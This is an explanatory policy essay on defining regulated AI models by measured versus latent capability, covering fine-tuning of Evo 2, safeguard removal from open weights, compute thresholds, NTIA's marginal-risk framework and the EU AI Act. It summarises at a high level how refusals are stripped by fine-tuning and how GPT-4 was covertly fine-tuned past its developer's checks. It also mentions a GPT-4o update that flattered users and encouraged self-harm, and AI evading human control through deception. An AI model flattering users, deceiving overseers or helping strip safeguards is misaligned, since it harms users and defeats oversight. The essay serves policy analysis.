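# Regulating AI models by what they could be adapted to do

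## What a model does now and what it could be adapted to do

Several governments place special duties on the developers of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, makes some developers evaluate their models for serious risks and protect them against cyberattack. These duties cannot sensibly apply to every model. One public repository, Hugging Face, reportedly held more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many apparently altered copies of others, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). A law therefore needs a test for which models it covers. The obvious test is what a model can do, but a model's abilities do not stay fixed after release. People who get hold of it can train it further, build software around it or remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

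The genome model Evo 2, for example, learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text, and biologists use it to predict the effects of mutations. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data, so that the model would be of little help to anyone trying to make such a virus more dangerous. The released model performs poorly on these viruses. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) briefly trained Evo 2 further on a group of related viruses, holding one species back. After less than an hour of processor time, the model predicted the genetic sequences of the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training.

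Further training helped much less when the researchers held back a whole genus, a wider grouping, and it made no significant difference in one of the two virus families they tried. Being able to predict a sequence also falls far short of being able to make a virus. Still, a regulator who tested Evo 2 on release would have recorded a weak model, even though someone else could have made it stronger within an afternoon by training it further. This raises the question of whether a law should treat the model as dangerous from the start.

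### What people can change

A model's weights store everything it has learned. The *Glossary* of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model and alter it. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, and the same procedure can teach a model to stop refusing requests.

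Other changes do not alter the model's weights. One is scaffolding, software around the model that gives it tools, a memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. Google's Big Sleep, for instance, connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger (a program for finding faults in software). Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as the first agent built on a language model to discover a "zero day", a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Users can also give a model more inference compute, the computation used to produce answers, by letting it reason for longer or by having it answer many times and keeping the best attempt.

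In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the new model gains some of the original's abilities. This complicates any rule tied to a particular file of weights, because a developer can use the original's outputs to copy some of the abilities that made it worth regulating.

Developers use safeguards to try to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some, such as trained refusals, are in the weights. Others, such as input and output filters or account monitoring, run alongside the model on the developer's computers. How well safeguards work depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and gives users access through a website or a programming interface (API), which it can restrict or withdraw. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download and nobody can recall. The Chinese company Z.ai can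 guard its own hosted service for its open model GLM-5.2, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that those protections no longer apply once someone else runs the weights.

### Why a test can understate a model

A model may fail a dangerous task because its safeguards suppress an ability that it has. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley, who directs the organization Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes a model's capability, which is the most help it could give, from its disposition, which is how much of that help it gives users. Hadley's group put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and got full refusals 57 percent of the time. Two of the models were copies from which third parties had removed the safety training, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Complying doesn't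 show that a model can do the task well, and Hadley notes that removing safety training can damage performance, but a test that records only refusals doesn't measure capability. Testers can avoid this problem if they have the developer's cooperation. When British and American government testers compared the open-weight Kimi K3 with closed US models, they ran the US models with system-level safeguards switched off, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The results therefore show what the US models can do, which is more than the public versions will do.

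Testers may also miss an ability that nothing is suppressing because their elicitation, the effort to draw it out, fails. A poor prompt or a clumsy scaffold can make a capable model look incapable, so failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than passing is that it has one. Goemans and colleagues argue that performance depends strongly on finding the best scaffold, which a developer may not manage before release. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists two related open problems: how to tell a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but was not correctly invoked, and how to prove an ability absent without testing every possible input.

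The ability may instead be absent but easy to teach. Evo 2 looks like only a partial example, because its developers had withheld the relevant data but the model still held some of the signal. Besides fine-tuning Evo 2, Wei and colleagues fitted a simple statistical readout (a "linear probe") to its internal activity, leaving its weights unchanged. The readout predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as a model whose developers had filtered nothing, although Evo 2's ordinary output had not shown this signal. There is therefore no sharp line between an ability that is absent and one that has not been drawn out, and an outside regulator will often be unable to tell which explains a given failure.

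A model can sometimes do a new task without further training if someone gives it the information it needs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a language model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls such help "assistance", meaning a change in the input that makes a task easier on that occasion, and distinguishes it from what a system stores. The distinction has some relevance for a regulator, because a person who can supply the right textbook already has much of the dangerous material. It is still unclear how far a model without this knowledge but with a search tool lags behind a knowledgeable one on complex real-world work.

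### Does a model that refuses have the ability?

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from the old idea that a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. For models, they propose that a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at that task.

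"Trying" here means a pattern in behavior that testers can check, and it implies nothing about a mind. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to reply 57 to everything gives the same correct answer to the original question but fails this check. The condition keeps lucky guesses and memorized answers from counting as abilities.

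Harding and Sharadin define the model as its weights and architecture. They treat prompts, filters and most scaffolding as conditions under which the model runs. A content filter that caught every harmful output would therefore only "mask" the ability, leaving it in the model. Safety training makes the model attempt harmful tasks far less often, but for most tasks it doesn't change how often an attempt succeeds. On this account, a model has the abilities that its safeguards suppress and those that testers have failed to draw out. If safety training were so thorough that a model never attempted a task under any prompt, most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin can agree only if they amend their account to consider which actions are practically available to the model.

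Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and so produces a new model. Strictly, anything only the new model can do was never an ability of the old one. The paper qualifies this in a footnote. If very little fine-tuning is enough to produce an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it, and the computation required could serve as a measure of how hard the ability was to elicit.

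That footnote is probably the most useful part for a lawmaker. The main definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, however hard they are to find, so a prompt that takes a minute to write counts the same as one that takes a skilled team a year. For a regulator worried about misuse, how easy an adaptation was and who could carry it out matter much more than whether it revealed an old ability or created a new one.

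### Who can make which changes

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Better prompts, added documents, scaffolding, more inference compute | Access to the running model |
| Distillation into another model | The running model's answers, in quantity |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a fine-tuning service that the developer offers |
| Cutting refusals directly out of the weights | The weights |
| Removing filters and monitoring | The weights and a computer to run them on, or the developer's consent |

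How much the type of release affects fine-tuning is disputed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects to rules aimed at open release because researchers have removed safeguards by fine-tuning both the open-weight Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through its developer's own service. Williams and colleagues cite another experiment, in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through an API, evading the developer's checks, until it acted on harmful instructions. Keeping weights closed therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's safeguards will stay in place. But the developer of a closed model can tighten the checks or shut down the service, which the publisher of an open model cannot do, so the same weights can be easier to adapt when they are released openly.

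### Putting a number on it

Developers increasingly ask a narrower question than what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues phrase it as "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" This gives a definition of latent capability. Choose a task and a way of scoring it, and write s for the score. For a model M, a budget B and a time T:

L(M, B, T) = the highest value of s(a(M)) over every adaptation a that costs at most B and takes at most T.

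Here a(M) is the model after adaptation, which can include leaving it unchanged. M is the model as released, open or closed, because the form of release determines which adaptations are available. B has to cover data, staff and computing, including the cost of running the finished product. L can never fall as B or T grows, because the extra need not be used. Any attempt, however skilled, gives only a lower bound on L, since someone else might do better for the same money.

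Measured capability is roughly L with B and T close to zero, though testers always use some prompting effort and running time. Evo 2 has been measured at two points on such a curve. As supplied, its rankings of mutations in human viruses had almost no correlation with laboratory results, averaging 0.034. About 29 processor hours of fine-tuning raised the average to 0.164, which is still weak but close to the score of a model trained on unfiltered data. Some developers already test further along the curve. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, says that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

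At the other extreme, where B has no limit, the measure no longer distinguishes between models. Harding and Sharadin observe that fine-tuning differs only in degree from training a new model that starts from the old one's weights. Given enough time, an actor could retrain almost any model until nothing of the original mattered, and reach whatever score the state of the art allows. Almost every model would then qualify as dangerous, including ones that it would make no sense to regulate. A rule based on latent capability therefore needs a limit on effort, and if the law doesn't set one, whoever applies it will have to.

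Setting that limit in money is difficult. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that one long hacking test cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same budget therefore buys about seventy times as many attempts on the cheaper model. If prices fall, L at a fixed budget can rise even if nobody changes the weights. Some resources also can't be bought. Goemans and colleagues point to classified data and government expertise, which can raise a model's performance only for the few who have them.

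### Four tests for a law

A measured-capability test covers a model if it scores above a set level in the form its developer supplies. The US executive order of June 2026 leans toward this approach by directing agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. A latent-capability test covers a model that someone could bring above the level with limited effort. The US definition of 2023 took this approach by including models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks. A compute threshold covers a model if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), regardless of what the model can do. An entity-based test places duties on a developer based on features of the company, such as its size, its spending or the kind of work it does.

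## The case for regulating by what a model could be modified to do

The best-known legal test of latent capability comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), created a category of "dual-use foundation models". People can adapt a foundation model to many different tasks. "Dual-use" is an export-control term for things that have both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. Companies developing such models, or showing an intention to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how the companies protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior.

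### What the definition covered

The definition covered only models that met all of its conditions. A model had to be trained on broad data, "generally" using self-supervision, in which a model learns to predict parts of its data without human labels. It also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. These conditions describe the large general models behind chatbots, but a specialized model could fall outside them however dangerous it was. For instance, the genome model Evo 2 was trained on DNA, which a lawyer could plausibly call narrow data.

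The last condition concerned tasks that could seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It covered a model only if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" on such tasks. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. It introduced them with "such as", which left the list open.

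The word "exhibits" alone would have limited the test to measured capability, but the words after it extended the test to latent capability. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained why in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023), an annotated copy of the order. He wrote that training a foundation model could cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying one often cost a few hundred, and a little more training could easily strip out its refusals. His explanation is about abilities that safeguards suppress, but the order's wording also includes abilities that a modification would add.

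Under the last sentence of the definition, a model counted even if its developer supplied it with "technical safeguards that attempt to prevent users" from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. Without that sentence, a developer could have argued that a model which refuses to discuss weapons exhibits no skill at making them. The sentence applied to both open-weight and closed-weight models. A developer had to describe its safeguards to the government but could not cite them to stay out of the scheme.

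Under the two provisions, a model with a dangerous ability met the definition no matter how hard its safeguards were to remove. If the developer had instead kept the ability out, perhaps by filtering the training data, the model met the definition only if someone could easily add the ability. In principle, this gave developers a reason to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model and to make it hard to add.

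### How 10^26 operations stood in for the definition

A company would have struggled to apply this definition to a model it was planning, since nobody can test a model before training it. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

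*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that this number alone determined whether a general-purpose model had to be reported. A company had to report a model above the threshold but not one below it, regardless of whether or how easily someone could make the model dangerous. While the interim rule applied, therefore, no company needed to work out what "easily modified" meant to know whether to report.

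According to Scharre, officials also wanted the threshold to capture future models and leave out existing ones. Leaked information put the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The lower threshold for biological models also departed from the definition, because a model trained on DNA could cross it without having broad data or tens of billions of parameters. Tim Fist, also at CNAS, welcomed this because he thought specialized biological models offered a clear route to serious harm in the near term.

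The order took the same approach to cloud computing. It directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models with "potential capabilities" useful for malicious hacking. Until the Secretary defined those capabilities, a model counted as having them if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a powerful enough cluster. In both cases the drafters were worried about what a model might do, but they used compute as the threshold because a company can count it in advance.

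### Why supporters look beyond the released model

Three months before the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the reasoning behind a test of this kind. It defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and stressed that it meant "could" and not "do". Many of the precautions it proposed, such as protecting the weights from theft and testing for dangerous abilities, have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. If the law covered only models with proven dangerous abilities, the duty to look for those abilities would begin only after someone had found them.

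Their case also rests on who can obtain a model. Training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Some would get it without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. In March a Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. The team later took its model offline over cost and safety concerns, but the instructions for reproducing it stayed available. The developer's own tests cover only the unmodified model, so on this view a regulator concerned with public safety should consider the most dangerous version that a hostile group could plausibly end up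 with.

Users also keep finding ways to get better results from models after release. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of asking a language model to reason step by step, which significantly improved performance on some problems. A test that was accurate at release can therefore become outdated even if nobody changes the weights.

When the weights are closed, the developer can respond to such discoveries. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* uses this case to show that publishers of open-weight models can release a better version but cannot stop people from keeping the old one. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), states that "there is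 no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

This irreversibility is probably the best argument for a latent-capability test. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers repeat a light risk assessment every three months or so and tighten access if they find new dangers. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict access, whatever a later assessment finds. The decision to publish is then the last point at which a rule aimed at the developer can prevent misuse, so a test applied then has to account for how other people will modify the model. Safeguards inside the weights offer limited help. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse some methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous material.

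Penalties after the fact are a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is large enough. Anderljung and colleagues want to regulate only models that could cause harm so serious that later remedies would be insufficient. Fining the developer would not undo an epidemic, and the people directly responsible might be criminals or hostile governments, whom no regulator can fine.

The argument from irreversibility is weaker for closed models, because although they can leak, their developers can usually correct problems that come to light. Among open models, the permanence of a release matters most when nobody has yet published anything comparable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag between advanced open-weight models and the best closed ones at only several months. If a group can already download an equally capable model, stopping the release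 of another prevents much less harm. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to examine the most capable open models before their release, but a weaker reason to examine every model that someone could adapt.

Two of the 2023 authors, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, have since focused on what a law should require and of whom. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which they wrote with others, discusses requirements such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and adopting security measures. Their 2025 paper with Williams is about the downstream developers who modify models. Meanwhile, advice to developers has come to include testing a model's possible descendants. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tells those planning an open release to consider a range of modified versions, including those made by merging models or editing the weights directly. It treats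 testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before release.

### A proposal to widen the definition

Some supporters thought the order's definition was too narrow. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the order had directed to prepare guidance on these models. *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) asked the agency to replace the "and" before the danger condition with "or".

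That one word would have brought in two groups of models. One is models of any size or design that are dangerous or could easily be made dangerous. FLI reasoned that new designs might become dangerously capable with specialized data or fewer parameters, and later work makes this a reasonable concern. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the level the company classes as "High" risk.

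The other group consists of all large general-purpose models, whether or not anyone has reason to think them dangerous. FLI argued that such models can have "latent or unanticipated capabilities" that a first inspection misses. This is true, but including them all would make the definition a test of size and generality for these models, regardless of what someone could modify them to do.

In its comment, FLI also favored focusing on the original developer because removing safeguards from published weights is "relatively trivial", which makes it very hard to set or enforce rules for everyone who builds on an open model. The original developer is easier to find and knows more about how the model works. FLI wanted the law to treat developers much like makers of defective products if users can easily get around their safeguards. Under its proposal, people who make harmful modifications would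 share the liability.

### The trouble with "easily"

The order did not say who would make the modification or limit their budget or time. A few hundred dollars of fine-tuning by a hobbyist probably counts as easy. It is much less clear whether a month's work by five specialists does, or a job that is routine for a leading AI company but impossible for almost anyone else. The order also set no threshold for "high levels of performance" or "serious risk", so a developer would have to make three uncertain judgments.

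*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that this kind of vagueness will lead some companies to do more than the law requires, to be sure they comply, and others to do less without meaning to and face punishment. Both will spend money arguing over which models count. An agency could issue a more detailed definition to settle this, but under US law its interpretation may not survive a challenge. The paper gives the example of an energy-efficiency statute that applied to any "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted this to include motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that motors of more than one horsepower were not small.

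The department won in 2011 because courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court later ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. If Congress now wrote "easily modified" into a statute without expressly telling an agency to define it, judges would decide for themselves what "easily" means, possibly years after companies had decided whether to release their models.

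The phrase could also cover many ordinary models. A general model that can explain chemistry and write code has many of the skills used in dangerous tasks, and someone could fine-tune it for those tasks. The minimum of tens of billions of parameters excludes small models but does not separate harmless large models from dangerous ones. Of the order's three examples, only the one about weapons implies a comparison with what non-experts could do without the model, because it is about lowering the barrier for them. The cyberattack example has no such baseline, so a model could meet it while adding little to the tools hackers already have.

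Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this. They call their own definition too imprecise for use in regulation and expect any definition to cover some models it should not. They also warn that regulators may stretch the list of dangerous capabilities over time. They acknowledge that their approach is circular, because someone has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the law requires that judgment. Some of them would have preferred to define the category by whether a developer is trying to exceed existing capabilities, for example by using more training compute than any model already in use. That definition is easier to apply, but it is not directly based on what the model could do.

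The order's definition applied to closed models as well as open ones, so the complaint in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that rules unfairly single out open models has little force against it. The paper also notes that under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. If a small fine-tuning run can remove refusals, the person who does it may escape those duties, which if anything strengthens the case for examining the original model.

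### Putting limits on the test

Supporters can answer many of these objections by writing the missing limits into the law. For example, a definition could cover any model that a small team of science graduates, with $100,000 and three months, could adapt to give substantial help with a listed task, compared with what they could achieve without the model. The figures are illustrative, but with a definition of this form, a company would know what it has to estimate.

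Lawmakers have already tried to set a budget for modification. The final version of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill used these thresholds to decide when a modified model became a new covered model, not whether the original was easy to modify. Ten million dollars is also more than ten thousand times the few hundred dollars that Scharre mentioned, so a threshold for "easily" would have to be far lower. But the bill shows that a legislature can express an amount of modification in money and computation.

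Naming a class of actor matters because the same modification can be easy for one group and out of reach for another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. A law could exclude national governments, whose resources no release rule is likely to offset, and be based on what a well-organized criminal group could do. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that an expert regulator maintain and revise a list of harms, with the legislature setting out the factors to consider so that the list does not keep growing. They would count a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly raised the risk above that posed by what people could already do.

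They also propose a clear exemption for models that have no reasonable chance of being dangerous, and suggest 10^26 operations as an initial cutoff. This would have freed small companies and universities from having to interpret "easily", but it would also have exempted every model known at the time. Someone could also publish a model just under the cutoff, and another developer could train it further until the total passed it. To address this, they suggest minimal requirements for openly releasing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the cutoff.

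Some companies can already run roughly this kind of test. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them for dangerous tasks and found that on average they still performed below its closed model o3. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that although assessing the worst case for an open model requires analyzing malicious fine-tuning, it remains unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously. Stating a budget makes the legal question precise, but a company may still be unable to answer it.

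"Could be easily modified" is much easier to defend as a reason to investigate a model than as a reason to forbid it, because imprecision matters less when meeting the definition has milder consequences. Under Order 14110, the company had to report. Scharre noted that it did not need approval to release the model, and that the order did not specify what would happen if officials found its safety measures inadequate. A company wrongly included would have lost some time and confidentiality, whereas the same wording in a licensing law could have blocked a harmless model.

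### How drafts from 2026 express the idea

Some federal drafts from 2026 also address potential harm, but in different words from the order's. In June, Representative Latta of Ohio offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which defines a security risk as "the potential for artificial intelligence" to do any of several things. These include substantially facilitating the development of chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, substantially reducing people's ability to control an AI system, and being vulnerable to theft of the weights or to distillation, if the result would be dangerous enough. Like the order, the amendment puts no limit on the effort needed to turn potential into harm. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about these risks or agree to delay a release, so a broad definition would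 give companies more freedom rather than more duties.

*The Frontier Act*, a House bill, relies on foreseeability. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to deaths or serious injuries on a large scale. If outsiders predictably modified a published model and caused such harm, a court might well find that the developer's release had contributed to it. "Foreseeable" would then cover some of the risks that "easily modified" covered in the order. The word is still vague, but judges have long applied it in negligence cases.

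The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, defines "material modification" and "substantial modification", according to its *Section-by-Section Summary*. The draft's main safety duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a regulator could identify most of the companies it had to supervise from their accounts, without first predicting what their models might be modified to do.

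## The case for regulating by measured ability and marginal risk

Others would base legal duties on what tests have shown a model can do and on how much that adds to the tools people already have. A developer could learn whether the law applied by running a known test and comparing the score with a known threshold, without having to predict what strangers might do with its model. Models that scored poorly or offered little beyond what a search engine provides would be exempt, so the regulated class should stay small.

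Michelle Lopes Maldonado makes this case in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. She describes an over-broad definition as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose risks that are far from catastrophic. She warns that the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's order, meant for a handful of models, will soon cover far more. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

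This approach combines two ideas that a law could adopt separately. "Measured" refers to the form of the model that testers examine, and "marginal" to what they compare it with. For example, OpenAI made a marginal comparison of latent capability when it compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss models with o3.

### How NTIA defined marginal risk

The US government set out its account of marginal risk in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Biden's order had requested advice on open-weight models, and NTIA published its report that July after receiving 332 public comments. It defined marginal risk as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce, compared with closed models or with other technologies. A risk had to meet three conditions to count:

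1. It is greater for open-weight models than for closed models of the same class.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that developers have already released.

NTIA included the third condition because nobody can retrieve weights once they are public. It noted that this condition matters most for policies that would restrict the release of weights.

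Suppose a new open model can guide a chemistry graduate through a difficult step in making a toxin. A regulator would first check whether the graduate could get the same guidance from a closed model, perhaps by rewording the request to get past its refusals. The next check would be whether textbooks, search engines or smaller models were just as useful, and the last would be whether an open model already online could do the same. The new model carries marginal risk only if it gives more help than all of these. NTIA gave no formula, but its conditions amount to roughly this:

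marginal risk = R(new open model) − the largest of R(closed models), R(other technology) and R(open models already released)

R is the expected harm people would cause with each. NTIA applied the same three conditions to benefits and thought the government should consider intervening when marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits.

By this standard, the evidence in 2024 was thin. NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet. It found the added risk of hacking unclear, partly because attackers could already download tools such as Metasploit for free. The finding on hacking was soon out of date. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces the executive order of June 2026 to the advanced hacking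 abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April.

### Why NTIA chose to monitor

NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out restricting them later. The agency argued in its *Recommendations* that prohibiting releases would also limit the evidence that researchers and regulators could gather. Its head described the approach to Axios (2024) as "monitor, but not mandate", but said the government might eventually need to impose requirements.

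Under NTIA's plan, officials would choose indicators to track for each risk, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses if it was crossed. NTIA particularly emphasized "leading indicators", which help officials anticipate what open models will be able to do. One is the performance of the best closed models, since open models tend to match it within months or years.

NTIA called the length of that delay the "policymaking runway". If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and open models usually catch up in eight months, the government has until about September to prepare. Restrictions work best before the first open release, so officials have to decide faster when the runway is shorter.

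An appendix illustrates the method with a grid for a weapon that someone might build with a model's help. The first indicator is how much education the person would need, from a doctorate down to that of an average adult. The second is where the person could get the materials, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local store. If someone with a master's degree could succeed using a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either certain classes of models or the materials. If the task still required a doctorate, the grid does not include restricting open weights as an option, wherever the materials came from. If an average adult could do it even though the law already tightly controls the materials, restricting models is the only option listed. NTIA stressed that the grid was only an example.

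NTIA also wanted better definitions of which models to watch. Biden's order covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion, outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. NTIA listed ten factors that officials might use instead, including performance on particular tasks, the quality of the training data and how many people use the model.

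### What became of the monitoring

NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It was counting on the new AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test leading models. Six months later, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report.

Some of the testing continued at NIST under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate their models for national security risks before release. CAISI has also published findings on Chinese open-weight models. It found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking lagged behind leading US models, and in April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The DeepSeek estimate comes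 close to measuring NTIA's runway, but it averages many abilities, and the delay for any one dangerous ability could be shorter.

The public part of this work then shrank. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials may still be tracking the indicators NTIA wanted, but outsiders have little way to tell whether any model has crossed a threshold.

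### The European comparison with the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models in existence, whereas NTIA compared it with what people could already obtain. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which include any model with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The word "recorded" suggests that the test is of measured capability.

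The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter the class. The first is for an evaluation with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, to show that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

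For that decision, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used in training and the types of input and output. They also include benchmark results, the number of tasks a model can do without further training, its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Another criterion is the model's reach, and a high impact on the EU market is presumed once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

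Two of these criteria, the ability to learn new tasks and access to tools, add some latent capability to a test that otherwise relies on measured results. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment", so no single criterion is decisive. This lets the Commission cover an unusual model that a fixed threshold would miss, but makes the outcome harder for a developer to predict.

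The Act leaves open how to measure high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study that the EU's publications office released, propose combining a model's scores on existing benchmarks of general ability, such as tests of science, mathematics and programming. In simplified form, the combined score is:

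C(M) = w₁b₁(M) + w₂b₂(M) + … + wₖbₖ(M)

Each b is model M's score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The weights come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores that best capture the differences among models. A model has high-impact capabilities if its combined score reaches a threshold based on a reference model, which the enforcing authority would choose. The study recommends updating the method every six months.

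A developer could calculate such a score itself, which would give it the notice that supporters of measured tests want. But the score reflects general ability, and a model can be dangerous without much of that. The genome model Evo 2, for example, would have no score on a programming test.

### A definition that CAISI would keep current

Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models, in consultation with the private sector, and update the definition regularly. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. She argues that rules based on training compute can treat equally capable models differently, partly because distillation can produce a capable model with little compute. A capability test could cover both the original model and the distilled one.

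She cites Article 3(64) as a law that already lets the category change as the technology does. Her test of relevant capabilities could still give different results from the EU's definition, because it depends on whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, while the EU's depends on how the model ranks against others. A lower-ranked model might be able to help someone make a pathogen, and the best model in a given year might not.

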